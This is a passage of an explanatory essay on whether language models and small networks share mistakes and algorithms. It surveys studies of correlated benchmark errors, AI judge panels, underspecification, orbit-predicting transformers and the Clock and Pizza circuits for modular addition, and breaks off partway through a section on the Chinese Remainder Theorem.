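Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The models' growing confidence alone probably doesn't explain the trend, since other measures of similarity gave consistent results.

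Faulty questions may contribute to this trend, because some answers marked wrong are correct. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A better model is more likely to give the true answer to a question with a faulty key, so such questions make accurate models look as if they share errors. Bradley checked only these extreme cases, so it is unclear how much of the trend faulty keys could explain.

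### Hundreds of language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on more models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the HELM questions have four.

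| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

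The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. Models built in similar ways make more similar mistakes, but that explains only part of the overlap. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures still give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong. Accuracy matters more on HELM, where two strong models from different companies are likely to match more often than two average models from the same company.

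The chance figures in the table are too low, however, because they assume that every wrong option is equally attractive. Suppose that on each HELM question one wrong option attracted three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. When two unrelated models were both wrong, they would then pick the same option about 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found. Their result shows that language models' errors are far from random, but not whether the models share anything beyond a tendency to pick the same tempting options. Testing that requires a null model in which some wrong options are more attractive than others.

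### Allowing for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried one on data from the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. The null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. The theory gives each test-taker j an ability θⱼ. It gives each question i a number dᵢ for how easy it is and a number aᵢ for how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Then

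P(j answers i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 98% chance on an easy question with d = 1, and a 16% chance on a hard one with d = −2. Once these numbers are fixed, the theory treats the models' answers as independent. If two models are still right or wrong together more often than the probabilities predict, the remainder is excess agreement.

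Jo and colleagues applied this to each answer option separately, so a model succeeds on an item by choosing the right option or by avoiding a particular wrong one. This turned the 14,042 HELM questions into 56,168 items, and it lets the null model account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions.

Treating every item as equally difficult produced strong correlations between the models' results, much as the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues do. Letting difficulty vary between items made the correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this analysis, much of the apparent similarity arises because some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model.

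Goel and colleagues also considered difficulty and decided it was not a significant confounder. The two findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Goel and colleagues asked whether difficulty could explain why similarity rises with capability, and found models only slightly more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues used a much more flexible adjustment, giving every option its own difficulty, and asked how much of the overall agreement then disappears.

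The null model may be too flexible, because researchers estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of the same models they are comparing. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees and which we would expect to behave alike. When the researchers fitted the null model to the forests alone, it showed no excess agreement, because any case that most forests got wrong counted as hard. The excess appeared only as they added other kinds of model, which got different cases wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked independent when compared only with each other, but correlated once the comparison included other companies' models.

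A null model with enough hidden question types can account for any amount of agreement. Theorem 1 of the paper by Jo and colleagues states that for any pattern of right and wrong answers among m models, however strongly correlated, a null model with at most 2^m types reproduces the pattern exactly, with the models answering independently once the type is known. For example, suppose two identical models are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on the rest. The null model can assign 70% of questions to a type that both models always get right and 30% to a type that both always get wrong. Results don't vary within a type, so once the type is known, one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. The null model therefore fits perfectly and shows no excess agreement, even though the two models are identical.

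Finding no excess agreement doesn't show that models work differently. A question may be hard for a group of models because they all approach it in the same way, and subtracting difficulty then also subtracts the effect of that shared mechanism. Difficulty is an alternative to a shared mechanism only if the same questions are also hard for systems that we know to be different. The models in HELM may be too similar for that test. Jo and colleagues found that they differ mainly in overall ability, and could not tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the analysis to detect dependence.

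The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data, where allowing each model two kinds of ability instead of one produced two clusters of models. The clusters corresponded to who had made the models and how, rather than to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues therefore accept that some of the excess agreement there is real. It suggests shared origins or development methods, which may or may not have produced the same algorithm.

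### Letters, options and writing style

Several studies from 2026 test narrower explanations for shared mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what a single general skill would predict. Such a group might reveal a gap in knowledge that several models share. The largest effect was a preference for certain answer letters. The small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" 81% of the time, so it appeared to know the questions whose answer was A. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

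Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the right option placed in each of the four positions, which a guesser has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing. This left only a marginal excess, which depended on two pairs of near-duplicate models, such as Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, and perhaps on Llama-3.2-1B. However, the test measures only whether answers are right, not which wrong option a model chooses, and it would usually miss a second shared skill half as strong as the first.

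*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared the wrong options that models chose on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models answered the same 46 questions. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 67%, 71% or 50% of the time, depending on the Claude model. A null model that kept each model's preferences for particular letters predicted 31%, 38% and 27%. Letter preference therefore doesn't explain the overlap, but each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the third is not statistically significant. The null model also doesn't account for wrong options that are tempting because of their content. Ding suspects that some questions are faulty, including one that all four models answered D but for which the answer key lists B.

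Questions without options avoid both problems. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates, with questions like "How many piano tuners are there in Chicago?" All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. With that common trend removed, different models' errors on the same question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Removing questions with a suspect answer key made little difference, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that this does not identify the cause. Learning from similar text could produce the same correlations, as could the way the questions were written.

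Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to separating the models from the questions. They compared how 38 models write and then tested whether models that write alike also fail alike on unrelated tests. To compare two texts x and y, they used a compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of x, the distance between the texts is

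[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where xy is one text followed by the other. The distance is small if the texts share patterns, because the second then adds little to the compressed length. They used 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and corrected for texts that merely use the same characters in similar proportions.

Tieman and Markou measured shared failures on ten benchmarks. Their null model accounted for each pair's error rates and, for each question, how strongly the other 36 models' wrong answers clustered on one option. On every benchmark, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer failures, after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Still, difficult questions alone would not make pairs with similar writing fail together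 more than other pairs do, so some of the overlap must come from the models. Tieman and Markou call what they measure diversity in the "generative process" but say it is not "recovered neural computation". Models trained on much the same text, for example, might write alike and fail alike without using the same algorithm.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reported the highest overlap in these studies, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper describes these errors as shared misconceptions but gives no chance level, which could be high. The 87% may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that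 two models failed would contribute at least 50%, even if they chose different options, and 67% on average if both chose at random among the three wrong options.

Models may have missed some of the hardest questions for reasons other than a shared mechanism. Several questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training. Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they preferred a specific option. In these cases, the models lacked the same information or were misled by the same kind of wording, which might also happen to systems with quite different algorithms.

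Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that models were grouped by capability rather than by the company that made them. This measure includes correct answers, so accurate models would have grouped together even if they made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right on 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions, so they must have given the same correct answer on at least 77% of them.

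### AI judges and majority votes

Shared mistakes cause practical problems whatever produces them. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and a judge that shares the other model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge after they controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B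 correct on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. If N judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18. On 5.1% of items all nine were wrong, and on 29% all nine were right, so a unanimous verdict could be wrong as often as 15% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a different panel of ten at 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

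Majority votes have the same weakness. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates of 30 copies of one model, which reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the estimates had been independent and not biased in one direction on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

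Someone who relies on a panel of models needs to know how often its members fail together, but not why, because shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion just as much whether they come from hard questions or a shared algorithm. These results are therefore good reasons not to treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation. But the effective number of judges doesn't measure how many different algorithms the models use.

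### Nearly identical mistakes

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 are an unusual pair in the HELM data. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of these (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. By comparison, two Llama models known to be related, one of which can also process images, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

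Difficulty and tempting options are poor explanations here. Even if they led unrelated models to match on 90% of shared errors, far above the HELM average, we would expect about 310 exceptions instead of four. The other models on the leaderboard faced the same questions and matched far less often. The most likely explanation is a common origin. The two names may refer to the same model, or to two light adaptations of one model. Distillation is also possible, though the student model would have had to copy thousands of its teacher's mistakes almost perfectly. A clerical error could also have recorded one model's answers twice.

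Methods for detecting copied models rely on the same comparison. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adapting a model usually changes it only a little. It therefore tests whether two models' outputs match more closely than those of several unrelated control models, which show how much agreement to expect by coincidence. *Stemma* (2026) likewise looks for pairs that are identical or linked by derivation, and classes two models as unrelated if they merely have similar architecture, training or performance.

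Near-total overlap in errors reveals a common origin, and models with a common origin are likely to share a mechanism. Giving the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both models get wrong is much weaker evidence. Models with the same algorithm could reach that figure, but so could models with different algorithms if they learned from similar text or if some wrong options were especially plausible.

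Overlap of that size is better evidence when the shared mistakes are ones that a proposed algorithm would make and rival algorithms would not. For example, the AI-written programs that used the wrong circle fail on certain sets of points that the correct method gets right. A few such inputs can distinguish the two methods better than thousands of questions on which both would make the same mistakes.

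## Do systems that agree on familiar questions still agree on unfamiliar ones?

A test covers only some of the possible inputs, so it never fully determines a system's input-output function. Suppose a task had 100 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. Two systems that agree on 90 could still differ on any of the other ten, and there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer those ten. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test. Most of the functions that fit its test results are absurd, and we wouldn't expect training to produce them, but several plausible ones may remain.

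More questions of the same kind may not help to distinguish between plausible algorithms. A better method is to write down two algorithms the systems might be using, find an input on which the algorithms give different answers, and test the systems on it.

### Finding an input that separates two rules

A crude rule for deciding whether one sentence implies another is to answer "yes" if every word of the second appears in the first. A better rule uses grammar to work out who did what to whom.

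| First sentence | Second sentence | Word-overlap rule | Grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | yes | yes |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | no | no |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | yes | no |

The example of the doctor and the lawyer can reveal almost at once which rule a system follows, whereas a thousand pairs like "She turned to him" would not. If a system departs from its rule on 2% of questions, a "no" on that example is 49 times as likely under the grammar rule as under the overlap rule (0.98/0.02).

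That ratio compares only these two rules. A system that answered "no" whenever two nouns changed places would also be right about the doctor and the lawyer, without using grammar. It would wrongly answer "no" for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the second sentence does follow from the first. So each input chosen to tell rules apart tests only against alternative rules that somebody has thought of.

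### A hundred runs of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on sentence pairs like these. They trained 100 copies on MNLI, a standard collection of examples, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that produces the answer.

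On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.75 if wrong labels split evenly. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. From these results alone, one could easily conclude that the copies had learned the same thing.

On pairs like the doctor and the lawyer, however, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0%, the score the overlap rule would produce, to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Random guessing would score 50%.

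Even the best copies had not learned the grammar rule. No copy scored above 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the correct answer is "no". The best copies were also not just checking whether the nouns had changed places, because every copy scored at least 99% on pairs like the one about the authors and the tourists. The results rule out all three simple rules for the best copies but don't show what those copies do instead.

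McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well, and that chance determines which one a copy reaches. The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes later support for this from Juneja and colleagues. They found in 2022 that the copies that did relatively well on the difficult pairs and those that failed lie in separate "basins", regions of low error with higher error between them. BERT is tiny by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence of how well today's models handle grammar. But the experiment shows that near-identical training and very high agreement on a standard test do not guarantee that models share the same input-output function.

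### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the familiar kind. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a term Leo Breiman used in 2001, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

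D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies gave different answers to 16% of ordinary photographs, but to 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

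Some of that extra disagreement is unsurprising, since the copies identified only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, and networks that are mostly wrong can differ in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the copies' scores varied more than they would if errors were spread randomly across the copies. They did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203), so some copies were better than others at the unusual pictures.

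Systems can still agree on unfamiliar inputs when they are wrong. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improves predictions on both the training data and a test set of the same kind, so two networks trained on those pictures would probably both learn to use it. Both might then miss the same cancers when there was no ink. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs can therefore reflect a flaw in shared training data, though in this case the networks would also share part of their method.

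How much two systems agree depends heavily on which inputs we choose. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement on real data with agreement on points spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. In one artificial example, two classifiers are each 94% accurate, so they must give the same correct answer on at least 88% of the test data, but they agree on only 45% of the whole range. The paper also compares a full decision tree with a heavily simplified one on 92 real datasets. On several, the trees agree on more than 80% of real cases but on less than 30% of the possible inputs.

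Many possible inputs never occur, such as a patient who is two metres tall and weighs ten kilograms. If two classifiers disagree about such a patient, the disagreement has no practical importance, but it shows that they compute different functions.

Agreement on familiar data can still help predict agreement elsewhere. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when researchers plot pairs of networks by their agreement on familiar data and on altered data, the points often lie close to a straight line, even for networks with different architectures. This happens where accuracy on the two kinds of data also follows a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets where accuracy does not follow a line, Camelyon-WILDS and SearchQA. The 2022 finding is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding, because a line can fit well across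 networks that range from weak to strong even when networks with the same score on familiar data scatter around it. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the score on ordinary photographs barely predicted the score on corrupted ones.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Two long-established algorithms can predict a planet's next position. One, based on Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along the curve. The other, based on Isaac Newton's laws, calculates the force on the planet from its current state and works out how it will move.

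In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). To test whether it had learned Newton's laws, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They reasoned that a model already using those laws should need only a few examples to get the forces right.

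The model did badly. Vafa and colleagues then searched for formulas that fitted its force predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the formulas they found instead was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance at all. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

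This shows that the model did not fall back on Newton's law when it adapted to a new task, but it doesn't show how the model had predicted the orbits. A similar experiment with the board game Othello shows more clearly what a model might learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took models that almost always predicted legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. A system that tracks the whole board and one that tracks just enough to find the legal moves could therefore agree on every legal move.

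*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model a separate symbol for each bin. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up.

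Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed (about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse). They conclude that the network that sees 100 positions fits ellipses and the one that sees two computes forces. Their measurements show that the information is present in each network, but not that the network uses it.

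One network might predict a planet's next position by computing forces from its latest two positions, while another fits a single ellipse to its whole history. On undisturbed orbits, their predictions would match apart from small numerical errors, so testing more of these orbits would not tell the methods apart. A disturbed orbit would distinguish them, for example one where a passing star knocks the planet onto a new path. The first network could soon predict the new path correctly, while the second would go wrong.

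### Current models on altered questions

To distinguish between ways a language model might reason, researchers often alter benchmark questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the right treatment should choose the new option, because that treatment is no longer listed, while a model that chooses whichever option is most strongly associated with the symptoms will choose a wrong one.

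DeepSeek-R1 and one of the other models each answered 63 of the original 68 questions correctly, so they gave the same correct answer to at least 58. On the altered questions they scored 57 and 40, so DeepSeek-R1 was right and the other model wrong on at least 17. The second model may have relied more on association, or it may just have been reluctant to choose "None of the other answers", a reluctance Manrique and colleagues noticed in their study of Colombian law. One could separate the two explanations by adding that option as a wrong answer and seeing how often each model chooses it.

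Newer models also diverge on harder versions of a task. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested how well models reason about the effects of policies. The models were right 98.7% of the time on one type of question. On counter-intuitive cases of another type, where guessing would score 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%.

Rewording the questions often separates models much less. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, and the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). Models that the researchers had deliberately trained on test questions did change rank sharply. Paraphrasing can therefore expose a model that has stored the wording, but it is a poor way to distinguish between two algorithms that both work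 from the meaning. Even trivial changes to a prompt can sometimes alter rankings, though. *Brittlebench* (2026) padded prompts that had no worked examples with quotation marks and line breaks, and six models' rankings before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.63 to 0.67.

Models with the same score can also differ in how closely their errors match people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on gestalt grouping, the way people organise separate marks and shapes into wholes. One task was to name objects from black silhouettes, which have no colour or texture and must be recognised by shape. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those matched the error consistency between two people (0.489). GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both 81.2% accurate, yet their error consistency with people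 was 0.460 and 0.329 respectively. This gap is uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes.

The difference between tasks is larger. Five Claude models each gave the most common human answer to 71.3% of the silhouettes. When they had to pick the odd one out of three colours, their agreement with people ranged from 32.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Always choosing the same position would have scored 35%. From the silhouette results alone, someone might have thought that any of the five could stand in equally well for a human viewer. Athreya and Malladi add that even close agreement with people does not imply human-like mechanisms.

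### What continued agreement rules out

If two systems keep agreeing on inputs chosen to separate particular algorithms, they are unlikely to be using two different algorithms from that set. If both answer that the lawyer must have visited the doctor, for example, they probably both rely on something like word overlap. If both answer "no", neither relies on overlap alone, though they may avoid the mistake in different ways. Each such result also narrows the range of input-output functions the systems could be computing.

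But no choice of inputs can distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, such as adding the numbers from 1 to n one by one and using the formula n(n+1)/2. Disagreement is more conclusive, because two systems that consistently give different answers to the same input cannot be computing the same function. They might still share an algorithm at a coarse level of description, like the two look-up programs with different misprints.

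Researchers can also compare more than the models' answers. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) finds that models with almost equal accuracy often differ sharply in how much an input has to change before the answer does. D'Amour and colleagues trained two models to detect eye disease. The reliability of the models' confidence was about equal on images from four familiar types of camera, but clearly different on images from a new type. If we count a model's probabilities as part of its output, these are still comparisons of input-output functions, so two algorithms for exactly the same function would match on them too.

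Algorithms that give the same output for every input, such as adding numbers in turn and using the formula, can still differ in how much time and computation they need. We can tell them apart by comparing which inputs take each one longer, since adding in turn slows down as n grows on any computer. Total running time would be misleading, because a fast computer might add a thousand numbers before a slow one finished a single multiplication. For language models that reason in writing, we can similarly compare which questions take each model the most steps.

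## Can small networks with identical answers run different algorithms?

The sum programs use different algorithms because programmers wrote them that way, but training might lead every neural network that masters a task to the same algorithm. Researchers have tested this idea on networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

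The task is small enough to check completely. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime number such as 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. If two networks get all of them right, they compute the same input-output function.

### Adding angles or averaging points

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms found in networks trained on this task. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the numbers are 30° apart, so 6 is at 180° and 8 is at 240°.

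The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. Adding 240° and 180° gives 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The point halfway between 6 and 8 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210°. Pairs of numbers with the same sum have their halfway points on one straight line through the centre. The line for 2 runs through 30° and 210°, with the halfway point of 0 and 2 towards 30° and that of 6 and 8 towards 210°. The lines for 1 and 3 are 15° away on either side, so each line runs down the middle of two thin wedges, like opposite slices of a pizza. The algorithm returns the number whose slices contain the halfway point.

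A network can find the right slice with simple arithmetic. If a point at angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, adding the coordinates of 8 and 6 gives X = −1.5 and Y = −0.87. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the next step computes

|X| − |Y| = 0.63 and (|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/√2 = 1.22.

Plotted as coordinates, these two numbers give a point at about 63°, and the nearest number on the dial is 2, at 60°. Because the calculation uses absolute values, both ends of the line give the same result. For 0 + 2, X is 1.5 and Y is 0.87, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this step.

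The two algorithms need different operations. Clock has to multiply, because it computes cos(x + y) as cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which a network's ordinary layers compute easily.

Unlike Clock, Pizza also can't distinguish between the sums of pairs that are opposite each other on the dial. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, which lies on every line. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, so Pizza can't tell these pairs' sums (8, 10 and 0) apart.

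This weakness shows up in the networks' scores. A network of this kind gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and returns the answer with the highest one. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The factor that the formulas share reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Pizza's extra factor is the distance from the centre of the circle to the halfway point. It depends on how far apart a and b are, so sums with the same answer can get different scores:

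| Sum (mod 12) | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

Networks get round the problem by adding up the scores from several circles. A circle with frequency k places consecutive numbers k/n of a full turn apart, so numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. One of the Pizza networks, which Zhong and colleagues call Model A, learned addition mod 59 and relied mainly on circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Numbers that differ by 10 are 183° apart on the circle with frequency 3, where Pizza's extra factor falls to 0.03, but only 43° apart on the circle with frequency 17, where the factor is 0.93. Model A got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

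Model A also had a companion for each main circle, with all the angles doubled. On a 12-hour dial, doubling the angles puts 1 and 7 in the same place, at 60°, so their average is no longer at the centre. The companion gives its highest score to 8, which is opposite that direction on the ordinary dial, at 240°. This rule is right for opposite pairs but wrong for sums like 1 + 1, where the main circle has to outweigh it. The companions had little influence in the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues suspect they were more useful early in training.

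*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this kind of combination as majority voting. Each neuron's contribution is biased by its frequency and phase, but these biases largely cancel across a varied enough set of neurons, so the network can be perfectly accurate.

### How the researchers told the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues compared Model A with a second network, Model B. Both are one-layer transformers, and they differ mainly in their attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information passes between positions in the input. Model B has normal attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so it can supply the multiplication that Clock needs. Model A's attention is the same for every input.

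| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | fixed | normal |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two models, but its measurements all match the labels in the table.

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to the point for *a* affects a score in the same way as the same small change to the point for *b*. The two effects should match in a Pizza network, because only the sum of the two points matters. In a Clock network, the points' coordinates are multiplied together, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

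Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the right answer depends on a − b. It is the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. Model A's low value means a − b accounts for most of the variation, as we would expect from Pizza's extra factor.

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in Model A and compared all the model's scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm until we know how well the alternatives fit.

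Both models get all 3,481 sums right, so their answers alone cannot distinguish them. Their scores can help, because distance irrelevance can be calculated from them without any other information. If we count the scores as part of the output, the two models compute different functions.

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks, varying the strength of attention from 0, as in Model A, to 1, as in Model B. Networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher attention strength, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks learned neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles. Zhong and colleagues left these out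 of the main comparison and did not work out how these networks add.

Besides attention strength, how the network combines its inputs also matters. These transformers with weak attention all add the points for a and b together before any other processing. When Zhong and colleagues instead gave the two points side by side to a simple network without attention, its scores usually depended very little on a − b, unlike those of a Pizza network.

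### One algorithm after all?

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Clock and Pizza looked like a counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network carry out a single abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

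The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us do modular addition using remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number below 12. For 8 + 6:

- On division by 3, 8 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
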